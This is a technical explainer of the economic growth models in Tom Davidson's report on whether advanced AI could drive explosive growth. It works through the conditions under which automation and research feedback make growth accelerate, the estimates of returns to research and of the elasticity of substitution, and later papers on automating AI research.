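# The growth models in Tom Davidson's explosive growth report and the conditions under which AI yields explosive growth

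## What does the report ask, and how do its growth models work?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines whether that rate could rise tenfold before 2100. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving. He calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double the economy in under three years. His accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates a tenfold speedup with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken only seven years at that pace.

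The question arose from Open Philanthropy's attempt to estimate when powerful AI might arrive. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that pushes GWP growth to 20–30% a year, and her draft forecast gave it about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Strong reasons from growth economics to expect 3% growth a year for the rest of the century would have cast doubt on that forecast, but Davidson found none. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, with a probability of roughly 30%, and that it would probably require AI able to replace people across a very wide range of work, including research. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow.

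Most of the technical argument is in the appendices. Appendix A contains replies to objections. Appendix B covers which theory best explains the steady growth of the past century, and Appendix C lists growth models with the condition under which growth in each keeps accelerating. The technical appendices contain the proofs, a comparison of two textbook models, and some small models that each test a single point. Appendix G converts the argument into probabilities, which Davidson describes as "not at all robust".

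Those conditions in Appendix C mostly concern super-exponential growth, in which the yearly growth rate itself keeps rising. Such growth isn't necessarily explosive. An economy that started at 2% growth and doubled its growth rate every century would take almost 400 years to reach 30%. Growth can also be explosive without being super-exponential, as in an economy that grew at a constant 35%. Meeting a model's condition for super-exponential growth therefore doesn't determine how soon growth reaches 30%, and Davidson allows that this could take a few decades even after machines can do all human work.

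### Output, capital and labor

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The commonest one in the study is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises the inputs to fixed powers and multiplies them:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L labor. The exponent α measures how much capital matters. Economists usually read it off capital's share of income, recently about 0.4. A second equation describes how capital changes:

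change in K per year = s × Y − d × K

where s is the share of output that people invest and d the fraction of capital that wears out. This already contains a feedback loop, since more output pays for more capital, which produces more output. But the loop runs down. With α at 0.4, doubling capital raises output by only 32%. Investment therefore also rises by 32%, while the amount of capital wearing out doubles. Eventually all new investment goes into replacing old machines and growth stops. The blog post by Davidson makes the same point with laptops: the first billion go to workers who badly need them, but after ten billion there is hardly anyone left to use another.

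For growth to continue, labor or technology has to increase as well. In the Solow-Swan model, the textbook exogenous growth model, the economist assumes that both grow at constant rates, and technology alone then determines the long-run growth of income per person. Most projections to 2100 that Davidson reviewed work like this. They don't help much in judging whether AI could change the rate of technological progress, because they assume that rate.

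The Cobb-Douglas function also builds in an assumption about how readily capital replaces labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets σ take other values:

F(K, L) = (α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Suppose labor stays at 1 and α is 0.4. If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed about 1.67, however many machines people build, because the machines need workers. If σ is 1, each doubling of capital raises output by 32%. If σ is 2, output approaches 0.16 × K as capital grows, so doubling capital eventually comes close to doubling output. Whether σ is above 1 matters for AI because, above 1, a shortage of workers no longer stops capital from driving growth.

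### Ideas and increasing returns

Technology differs from machines and workers in that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists therefore call ideas nonrival. Charles Jones (2021) illustrates this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* by comparing computers with software. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once.

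If a country copied every factory, with its machines and workers, output would double, because the new factories could use the existing designs. Capital and labor together therefore have constant returns to scale. If technology doubled too, output would quadruple in the Cobb-Douglas formula above. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling every input more than doubles output.

Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs are accumulable, Davidson's term for inputs that increase when output does. In the simplest case, capital K is the only input, output is Y = K^a, and capital does not depreciate. Capital then grows at the rate s × K^(a−1), where s is the share of output invested. As capital builds up, this rate falls if a is below 1, stays constant if a is exactly 1, and keeps rising if a is above 1. In a Cobb-Douglas function with several inputs, the sum of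 the exponents on the accumulable inputs determines which case applies, though technology complicates this because it may get harder to improve as it advances.

Davidson uses this mechanism to explain economic history. Until about 1880, more output meant more food and more people, and more people had more ideas. Capital, labor and technology were all accumulable, so growth sped up. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output still made people richer but no longer increased the population, so labor stopped being accumulable, and per-person growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. The early part of this account is shaky. Data from before 1500 are poor, and most papers on very long-run growth emphasize a one-time break around the industrial revolution.

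### The semi-endogenous model

The study leans most on a model of the period since then. In the research-driven models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology rose with the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its research workforce would grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version. Its research equation is:

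new technology per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers and δ a constant. The exponent λ is usually 1, or a little less to allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The returns to research, φ, describe how existing technology affects further research. Past discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and less productive if it is negative, perhaps because the easy discoveries have already been made. The model requires only that φ be below 1, which means that each further 1% advance takes more research than the last.

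Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ) × g. Setting the two equal gives the steady rate:

g = λn / (1−φ)

The economy also moves toward this rate. When technology grows faster than this rate, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and g falls, and when technology grows more slowly, g rises.

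If λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, the figure Davidson uses from work by Bloom and colleagues on the United States, then 1−φ is 3.1. Each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. If it grows by 1%, technology grows by about 0.3%. Income per person grows somewhat faster than technology, because better technology also leads to more investment in capital. With α at 0.4, income per person grows by roughly 2.2% a year in the first case, which is close to the historical US rate, and 0.5% in the second.

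The share of people who do research does not appear in the formula. Raising that share speeds up growth for a while and leaves the country permanently richer, but the long-run growth rate returns to its previous level. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research generates the growth but, as Jones (1995) stressed, the long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth.

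### Why Davidson prefers this model

In Appendix B, Davidson argues against the alternatives, most of which give steady growth only if some parameter has one exact value. For example, if the number of researchers is fixed and φ is 1, as in the earlier research-driven models, technology grows at a constant rate. If φ is 1.1, the growth rate rises by about 7% each time technology doubles, and technology reaches infinity in a finite time. If φ is 0.9, the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling and approaches zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and it is hard to see what would hold φ at exactly 1. Better tools speed up research and the exhaustion of easy discoveries slows it down, but these effects are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

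Models in which growth comes from accumulating capital or skills have a similar problem. In the economist Frankel's 1962 model, doubling the capital per worker has to make workers exactly twice as productive, though 1.9 or 2.1 times would seem just as reasonable. The growth theorist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models requires some condition of this kind. The proof does not show that every such condition is implausible, and Davidson says Growiec agrees with him on this.

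The semi-endogenous model also has a knife-edge condition, because it requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially. Jones defends this assumption by arguing that population growth is a historical fact, which a model may take as given, and that people reproduce in proportion to their number. The second defense seems much weaker, since people in rich countries have been choosing smaller families for over a century. The first justifies using the model for the past but gives little support for using it to predict the future. The model also holds φ constant, but Davidson points out that φ could vary between, say, −3 and 1 without growth either disappearing or becoming infinite.

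On this basis, Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to the semi-endogenous account of recent growth, which implies a slowdown. The United Nations expects population growth to fall over the century, and the share of people doing research cannot rise forever, so the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and so will technology. He still gives a 20–25% chance that some mechanism, perhaps one nobody has identified, will keep growth per person steady until 2100.

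The model fits the historical data less closely than its formula implies. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more education, a better match of talent to jobs and a rising share of researchers, none of which can continue indefinitely. So the American economy was growing well above its long-run rate, and growth stayed constant partly by luck, because temporary boosts made up for slower population growth. This strengthens the forecast of a slowdown, but it also makes the steady 2% weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. Davidson concedes that good evidence for or against any growth theory is hard to find.

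The most serious counterexample in Appendix B is the model in Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), which he built to give constant growth without a knife-edge condition. In the model, firms invest in better technology, and this investment has increasing returns that would normally make growth explode. But profits also attract new firms, which spread the investment more thinly, and market incentives bring them in at just the rate that keeps growth constant.

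Davidson has several doubts about Peretto's model. He suspects that a knife-edge remains in the fixed cost each firm pays to produce, which Peretto sets proportional to the firm's technology, Z. Peretto confirmed to him privately that a cost proportional to Z^0.9 would not give exponential growth. However, nobody had worked through the mathematics, and the exact proportion may be defensible, since otherwise fixed costs might shrink to nothing or take up all of a firm's spending. The model also oddly implies that if a government banned new products and investment in technology stayed a constant share of output, output would become infinite in finite time. And it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although in reality a few companies dominate many industries. This last objection is weaker if "firms" in the model stand for separate products. Despite these doubts,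 the model slightly raised his expectation of steady growth.

### What AI would change

In the formula λn/(1−φ), n depends on how many children people have and how many of them go into research, so extra output doesn't raise it. Davidson changes this assumption in his "AI robot" scenario, a deliberately extreme thought experiment in which machines can do every human task more cheaply than a person can. Total labor is then human labor plus AI labor, and firms can add to the AI part by investing, just as they add to any other capital. This makes labor accumulable again, as it was before 1880, but through AI systems instead of children. More ideas raise output, which pays for more AI workers, who produce more ideas.

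Even with φ at −2.1, a research workforce that grew by 30% a year would eventually raise technology growth to nearly 10% a year. Higher output would then pay for more AI researchers, so n could rise too. Whether it keeps rising depends on whether this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research and the drag from fixed factors such as land. Davidson also acknowledges that economists built these models to explain a century in which labor could not be accumulated, and that the models may not hold in an economy where it can.

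## How replaceable must labor be when research drives growth?

In Jones's 1995 research equation, people do all the research and machines play no part, so the equation cannot show what happens as machines take over more of the work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added capital to it in a 2017 paper on AI and growth. Davidson uses their model in Appendix C, with land as an extra input:

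Y = A^η × K^α × L_Y^γ × W^(1−α−γ)

new technology per year = A^φ × K^β × L_A^λ × W^(1−β−λ)

L_Y is the number of people producing goods, and L_A is the number doing research. W is land or anything else in fixed supply, such as the energy that arrives from the sun each year. The exponent η measures how strongly technology raises output, while α and β measure how much capital matters in producing goods and in research, respectively. Including land makes the model more conservative, because when capital and labor double but land stays fixed, output less than doubles.

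In this model more capital speeds up research, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more capital. Growth keeps accelerating if

ηβ / (1−α) > 1−φ

The left side measures the strength of this feedback, and the right side measures how quickly research gets harder. The condition is the same whether the human workforce stays constant or grows exponentially, so for simplicity we assume it stays constant.

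### Where the condition comes from

Ignoring depreciation, the growth rates of capital and technology are proportional to two fractions:

g_K ∝ A^η / K^(1−α)

g_A ∝ K^β / A^(1−φ)

Capital growth rises when the top of its fraction grows faster than the bottom, which requires η × g_A > (1−α) × g_K. For technology growth to rise, β × g_K must exceed (1−φ) × g_A. Both growth rates therefore rise only while the ratio between them lies between two limits:

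(1−φ)/β < g_K/g_A < η/(1−α)

If capital grows too fast relative to technology, diminishing returns slow its growth. If it grows too slowly, the new machines cannot make up for the increasing difficulty of research. Capital growth can stay within both limits only if the lower one is below the upper one, and rearranging that inequality gives Davidson's condition.

A full proof also has to show that the economy ends up inside the gap. The proof in Davidson's technical appendices, by Guilhermo Costa, relies on the false claim that if the growth rate of either capital or technology is rising, the other must be rising too. For example, if technology is growing quickly and capital hardly at all, capital growth will pick up while technology growth slows. Davidson has since added a note thanking the economist Philip Trammell for finding an error in the proof. He doesn't identify the faulty step, but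 it is probably this one.

The same condition still applies. When the ratio g_K/g_A is below both limits, capital growth rises and technology growth falls, so the ratio goes up. When it is above both, the reverse happens. Some algebra shows that the ratio settles at (η+1−φ)/(1−α+β), which always lies between the two limits, whichever is larger. From then on, both growth rates rise if the condition holds and fall if it fails.

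Trammell found an error in the original proof by Aghion, Jones and Jones as well, according to Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. Trammell supplied a correct proof, but Jones suspected that a neater one existed, and in December 2025 he got one from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. It replaces capital with k = K^(1−α) and technology with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns that each variable has on its own growth. Without depreciation, this leaves

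change in k per year ∝ a^(η/(1−φ))

change in a per year ∝ k^(β/(1−α))

Multiplying the two exponents gives the "loop gain", the amount by which one trip around the feedback loop amplifies an initial improvement. If the loop gain is above 1, a eventually grows at least as fast as a raised to some power greater than 1, so it reaches infinity in finite time. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it is a stronger result than a growth rate that merely keeps rising. Depreciation can delay it but not prevent it. No real economy could follow such a path to the end, so the model must stop applying at some point.

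### How far away the tipping point is

Davidson sets η to 1 and rounds Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ to −2. With capital's share of income at 0.4 in both goods and research, the left side of the condition is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the right side is 3. The growth rate of capital would rise only while capital grew less than 1.67 times as fast as technology. The growth rate of technology would rise only while capital grew more than 7.5 times as fast as technology.

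If the capital share rises equally in goods and research, the tipping point is 0.75, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. If the research share instead stayed at 0.4, the goods share would have to exceed 0.87. A goods share of 0.67 would be enough if machines did all the research.

Full automation would easily pass this test unless land is very important, because labor's exponent would be added to capital's. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Capital's exponent could therefore reach about 0.95, which would make the left side 19.

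Davidson thought the economy was unlikely to reach the tipping point within a couple of decades but might do so by 2100. The capital share had risen by 5% over the previous 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, the share would take another 140 years at the same pace to rise from 0.4 to 0.75, so reaching the tipping point by 2100 would require much faster automation.

Davidson also writes that explosive growth would follow within a few decades of passing the tipping point. In the model, the delay depends heavily on how fast the economy is already growing.

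With both shares at 0.8, an economy on its long-run path would take about 630 years to go from 3% annual growth to 30%. With both at 0.95, it would take 180 years starting from 3%, but only 40 years starting from 10%. A timeline of "a few decades" is therefore plausible only if automation itself first lifts growth to something like 10%, for example because cheap machines quickly enlarge the workforce.

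### Why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line

Davidson gives the tipping point limited weight because it disappears in the more general CES version of the model, where σ can differ from 1 and can take different values in goods and in research:

Y = A^η × F(K, L)^α × W^(1−α)

new technology per year = A^φ × F(K, L)^β × W^(1−β)

Here α and β have a different meaning. They measure the returns to capital and labor together, so their usual value is 1, or slightly less to allow for land, rather than the capital share of 0.4.

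If σ is below 1, the exponent ρ in the CES function F is negative, so the capital term K^ρ shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates, and in the long run F behaves like L. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, the capital term comes to dominate, and F behaves like K. Making these substitutions gives four cases:

| σ in goods | σ in research | Condition for lasting acceleration | Result with η = 1 and φ = −2 |
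|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No acceleration |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | α ≥ 1, or φ > 1 | Acceleration only if land plays no role (α = 1) |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηβ > 1−φ | No acceleration, since β would have to exceed 3 |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ | Acceleration if α and β are both 0.9, since 9 > 3 |

In the last case, Davidson's web page has "α + β = 0.9", which must be a slip. If α and β were each 0.45, the left side would be only 0.82 and the condition would fail. With α and β equal, land's exponent could be up to 0.25 without preventing acceleration.

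The AI robot scenario belongs in the last row, because machines that replace people perfectly make σ infinite. Mathematically, any σ above 1 leads to the same condition, but getting there may take an enormous amount of capital. Suppose capital starts out earning 40% of income. For its share to reach 75%, capital per worker has to rise about 20-fold if σ is 2, and about 15-million-fold if σ is 1.1. An AI system that pushed σ only just above 1 would therefore have little effect on growth for a very long time.

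### Automating goods but not research

The second row of the table shows how little acceleration can mean in practice. With α = 1 and σ above 1 in goods, output eventually approaches A × K, up to a constant, and capital grows at the rate s × A − d. Growth therefore rises whenever technology improves. But research still depends on a fixed number of people, and with φ at −2 the research equation becomes

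new technology per year ∝ 1/A²

In the solution, A³ rises by the same amount every year, so technology grows as the cube root of time. If technology starts out growing by 1% a year, it takes about 233 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again. Growth is sub-exponential throughout, because the growth rate keeps falling.

The result changes if σ in research is exactly 1, which keeps capital's share in research constant. Trammell and Korinek show that automating goods production then gives hyperbolic growth, as long as that share is not negligible.

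Growth could be explosive from the start, even without much acceleration, if machines were productive enough. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000. If that hardware could do the work of an average American worker, the paper calculates, output would grow by more than 30% a year with a saving rate of about 20%, even if technology did not improve. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes software as efficient as the brain, leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and requires that machines wear out at well below 30% a year.

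Machines might not even have to replace workers throughout goods production. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, while consumer goods still require workers. If consumer goods production is Cobb-Douglas with a capital exponent of 0.4, capital growth of 30% a year raises consumption by 12% a year. But if σ is below 1 in consumer goods, the supply of workers still limits consumption.

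### Do other economists find the same conditions?

Trammell and Korinek derive the Cobb-Douglas condition using the simplifying assumption that capital stays proportional to output. K is then proportional to A^(η/(1−α)), and substituting this into the research equation shows when technology growth rises with A. The assumption gives the correct threshold but overstates how quickly growth accelerates beyond it, because capital then lags behind output.

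Erdil and Besiroglu use a slightly different model, in which society invests part of its output directly in research. In Davidson's notation, they find hyperbolic growth if

λ/(1−φ) + α > 1

This rearranges to Davidson's condition with η equal to 1 and λ in place of β. They take λ/(1−φ) to be 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues, so capital's exponent in goods production has to exceed 0.68. That threshold is lower than Davidson's 0.75 because research in their model needs no human researchers.

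The agreement suggests that the algebra is correct, but it isn't independent evidence about the world, because both studies use the same kind of model and the same estimate of how quickly research gets harder. Davidson also commented on the review, and Open Philanthropy supported it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude only that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, even given AI that can do most or all human work. They worry about regulation, production bottlenecks, and applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

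### What the evidence suggests about σ

Across the economy as a whole, σ so far appears to be at most 1, according to Trammell and Korinek, who draw on a 2022 review of the evidence by Gechert and colleagues. This is weak evidence about future AI, because the estimates are based on machines that could do only a small part of what people do.

For research, the most relevant evidence comes from AI development, where much of the capital is computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in wages relative to computing prices to estimate how easily AI firms can substitute between researchers and computing power. When they measured computing power directly, they got a σ of 2.58, which implies easy substitution. When they instead counted the experiments that firms could run at the scale of their most advanced models, they got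 −0.10. Since σ cannot be negative, this implies a value of roughly zero, so extra researchers are of little use without extra experiments.

The two results differ because a unit of computing got cheaper, while an experiment at the frontier got more expensive as models grew. The same shift in spending therefore points to substitution in the first case and complementarity in the second. Both estimates are well away from 1, on opposite sides, so better statistics alone would probably not reconcile them. Choosing between them depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as models do. Whitfill and Wu also caution that much of the variation in their data comes from firms scaling up training over time, and that they treat all researchers as equally skilled.

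Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive and proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below 1, but its σ measures substitution between different research tasks, not between researchers and computers.

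A low σ between researchers and experiments would not necessarily stop the feedback in Davidson's model. The bottleneck in that model comes from human researchers, whose number doesn't rise with output. AI systems that could do the researchers' thinking would run on computers, so investment in computing power could supply both the thinking and the experiments. Research could then keep speeding up as long as the economy kept building more computers and the feedback was strong enough. A low σ is a much bigger obstacle to acceleration from better software alone, because a fixed stock of computers would limit the number of experiments no matter how many AI researchers it could run.

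## Can diminishing returns to research prevent explosive growth?

Most of the conditions above compare the strength of a feedback loop with 1−φ. A low enough φ would therefore rule out acceleration, and −2.1 is already low. That estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who compared the growth of research effort with the growth of the technology it produced. Their method amounts to rearranging the formula for steady growth, g = λn/(1−φ), into

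1−φ = λn / g

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that λ is 1, so φ depends only on how much faster research effort grew than technology. In the United States as a whole, research effort grew about 3.1 times as fast, so φ is about −2.1.

Computer chips give a much higher φ, even though they are the study's best-known example of research getting harder. By the time of the study, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times and the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. The ratio of researcher doublings to density doublings is about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. It is this high because φ measures how much harder research gets with each doubling of the technology, and each doubling of chip density made research only slightly harder.

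The assumption that λ is 1 matters more for the speed of technology growth than for whether growth accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that λ is difficult to estimate for the whole economy, because it is hard to separate from the diminishing returns that come with technological progress itself. If λ were 0.5, the same American data would give a φ of −0.55, but the ratio λ/(1−φ) would still be 0.32, and the conditions for acceleration generally depend on that ratio. However, a tenfold increase in research effort initially raises technology growth tenfold if λ is 1, but only about threefold if λ is 0.5.

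Other evidence suggests that both parameters may differ from the values Bloom and colleagues used. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. One found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which suggests a φ well above −2.1. The other found strongly diminishing returns to adding research input, which suggests a λ well below 1. These differences have opposite effects on λ/(1−φ). The results also depend on whether economists measure research by spending or by staff, and its output by patents or by productivity.

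### Why research effort might keep up

Davidson replies that if AI can do the research, higher output would fund more of it. Research effort could then grow by more than the factor of 8.6 that each doubling of technology requires when φ is −2.1.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates what would happen if AI raised research effort fivefold every year for a decade, or almost ten-million-fold in total. Diminishing returns are so severe that technology would rise only about 50-fold. But that is still average growth of 48% a year, and more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. The calculation assumes the growth in research effort, so it doesn't show that the economy could sustain it.

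The historical models in Appendix C make research effort depend on output. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, built one in 2020 to fit data on world output since 10,000 BCE. In Davidson's simplified version, and without depreciation, the main equations are:

Y = A × K^α × L^β × W^(1−α−β)

new technology per year = s_A × A^φ_A × Y

Here β is labor's exponent in producing goods, and s_A is the share of output that goes into research. Capital and labor also grow through the investment of fixed shares of output. Growth accelerates if

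α + β > −φ_A / (1−φ_A)

Roodman's φ_A differs from the φ in the Jones model because the input to research in Roodman's model is output rather than researchers. The data from Bloom and colleagues imply a φ_A of about −3. It makes sense for φ_A to be lower than φ, since research spending grows faster than the number of researchers when their pay rises.

Suppose land's exponent is 0.1, so that α + β is 0.9. If capital and labor rise in proportion to output, each doubling of technology eventually raises output by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If φ_A is −3, keeping technology growing at the same rate requires only 2^4, or 16, times as much research spending per doubling. Diminishing returns would prevent acceleration only if φ_A were below −9.

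If labor doesn't respond to output, however, doubling technology raises output only about 3.2-fold with a capital exponent of 0.4, far short of the required 16-fold increase in research spending. Growth then accelerates only if φ_A is above about −0.67.

Michael Kremer's 1993 model leaves out capital and assumes that population rises until income per person is back at subsistence level. If α is now the exponent on population, and land has the remaining exponent of 1−α, growth accelerates if

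α > 1 − λ/(1−φ)

With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, α has to exceed 0.68. One of Davidson's technical appendices wrongly rearranges the condition as α > (1−λ)/(1−φ), which any positive α would satisfy when λ is 1. Kremer's high-end estimate for land's share, based on sharecropping contracts, was one-third, which puts α at two-thirds. Doubling technology would then raise population eightfold, just short of the 8.6-fold increase needed to keep technology's growth rate from falling. In a modern economy, where land matters much less, AI labor that grew with output would easily meet the condition.

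Charles Jones's 2001 model of long-run growth has almost the same condition, α > 1 − λη/(1−φ), where η is again the exponent on technology in producing goods. But in that model, population growth first rises with income, then falls as parents choose to work more and have fewer children. This lets the model describe both the long acceleration of growth and its end.

### Did falling fertility end the acceleration?

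Davidson concludes from these models that growth stopped accelerating mainly because fertility fell, not because research got harder. In Roodman's model, growth can accelerate with a φ_A of −3 if population rises with output, but not otherwise. In Jones's 2001 model, a φ of 0.5 fits the long-run data best, but lowering it to −2 doesn't change whether growth accelerates, provided α is above two-thirds. Growth accelerates while population responds to output, then becomes steady once population grows at a constant rate.

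This argument has a weakness, because estimates of φ_A vary greatly with the period:

| Data | Estimated φ_A | Acceleration if labor rises with output? | Acceleration if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| World output since 1000 CE | −1.3 | Yes | No |
| Twentieth-century US research | −3 | Yes | No |

If φ_A had been 0.2 and stayed there, growth would have kept accelerating after fertility fell. The explanation for why it didn't would then have to include research getting harder. Davidson responds that the steady growth of the past 120 years is strong evidence against such a high φ_A today, and that Roodman's estimate may include the effect of one-off changes such as better institutions. We can't infer what φ_A was before 1880 from the first point, and although the second might help, nobody has separated these effects in the data.

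Jones's 2001 model avoids this problem only because it leaves out capital. In the Cobb-Douglas model with capital exponents of 0.4 in both goods and research, growth accelerates even with a constant population if φ is above 0.33. Jones's historical value of 0.5 would be high enough.

Some separate evidence suggests that larger populations produced more technology. Kremer compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate, and a ranking provides little evidence about the size of φ.

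These doubts weaken the historical precedent for AI restarting the acceleration more than they weaken the models' prediction. If labor became accumulable again, the models would still predict acceleration at today's low estimates of φ, provided land's exponent is small.

### Automated research with human-made goods

Automating research may not be enough if people still have to produce the goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones raised this objection, which they call "search limits", using a model in which machines do all the research:

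Y = A × L

new technology per year = A^φ × K

When σ is below 1 in goods and above 1 in research, and η and β both equal 1, growth accelerates only if φ is above 0. Doubling technology doubles output, which allows twice as many research machines. Keeping technology growing at a constant rate after that doubling requires exactly twice as many machines if φ is 0, but 8.6 times as many if φ is −2.1.

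If φ is −2 and machines never wear out, technology eventually rises by the same amount each year. On that path, technology growing by 1% a year takes 100 years to double and another 200 to double again. Technology grows faster than it would if people did the research, but its growth still slows down. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one unless production is also automated.

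Davidson's first reply is that growth could still rise for a while as research effort surged, and a larger surge could sustain it for longer. Research effort would first have to jump about 20-fold to lift technology growth from 1.3% to 30%. Ten years of 30% growth would raise technology almost 14-fold, so with φ at −2.1, research effort would then have to rise a further 3,400-fold or so over the decade. The fivefold annual increases in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would be more than enough, but a single large increase would produce only a short burst. Davidson's probability of explosive growth covers only episodes longer than ten years.

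The reply Davidson finds most convincing is that automated researchers could work out how to automate goods production too. This is plausible, because automating a task is largely a research problem. But the reply assumes away the objection's premise that people still make the goods, and doesn't show that growth would explode if they did. Even after AI systems had designed suitable robots, companies would have to build and install them.

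### Faster progress in making AI

Davidson also argues that φ could be positive in the fields that matter most for AI, even if it is negative in the economy as a whole. He illustrates this with a model that has two kinds of technology. Ordinary technology, A, raises output, while investment technology, A_inv, determines how efficiently the economy makes new AI systems. K is the number of AI systems, half of which work on each technology:

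Y = A × L

new A per year = A^φ × K/2

new A_inv per year = A_inv^φ_inv × K/2

new K per year = s × A_inv × L

The last two equations correct apparent misprints on Davidson's web page, which has A^φ_inv in both, so A_inv would have no effect on anything. With A_inv restored, the two equations have the same form as the search-limits model, so the number of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate if φ_inv is above 0, whatever the value of φ.

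For φ_inv, Davidson points to the estimate of 0.8 for computer hardware and to 0.85 for machine-learning software, from data in a 2020 paper by Besiroglu. Both are far above 0, but output accelerates much less than the number of AI systems. With φ_inv at 0.8 and φ at −2.1, ordinary technology eventually grows only about a ninth as fast as K. Output growth reaches 30% about seven months before the model reaches infinity, when the number of AI systems is already rising more than tenfold a year. So the model shows that growth can accelerate despite a negative φ in most of the economy, but it gives little support to a long period of explosive growth with human-made goods.

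Recent work has focused on software, because better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers. The usual test, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown. This is the same as testing whether λ/(1−φ) is above 1 for software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that it probably is.

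That finding measures research effort by the number of human researchers. If the growing supply of computing power for experiments also drove past progress, this measure understates the inputs and makes the returns look too high. Limits on how much research can happen in parallel are another reason for caution, as the title of Epoch AI's article indicates. A million AI researchers working at once may achieve much less than fewer researchers doing the same amount of work in sequence.

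Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* considers three feedback loops and puts the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments, not statistical estimates, but they suggest that considering only software could be misleading.

### The 2026 model

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller mathematical treatment in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It replaces the single research sector with a network of sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better chips, for instance, can speed up software research. In a second, economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates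 if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The paper calls any super-exponential growth "explosive", so its condition doesn't involve a 30% threshold.

A simplified Cobb-Douglas example shows how the loops can add up. Suppose that better software and better chips both increase the amount of research AI can do. If 1% more research effort eventually improves a technology by r%, where r = λ/(1−φ), and AI does a share f of the research in that field, then 1% more AI research improves the technology by about f × r%. Leaving out the economic loop, progress accelerates if

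f_software × r_software + f_chips × r_chips > 1

If λ is 1 and φ is 0.8 for chips, r_chips is 5, so automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25 to the left side. Fully automated software research would then need a return of only 0.75, instead of 1, to reach the threshold.

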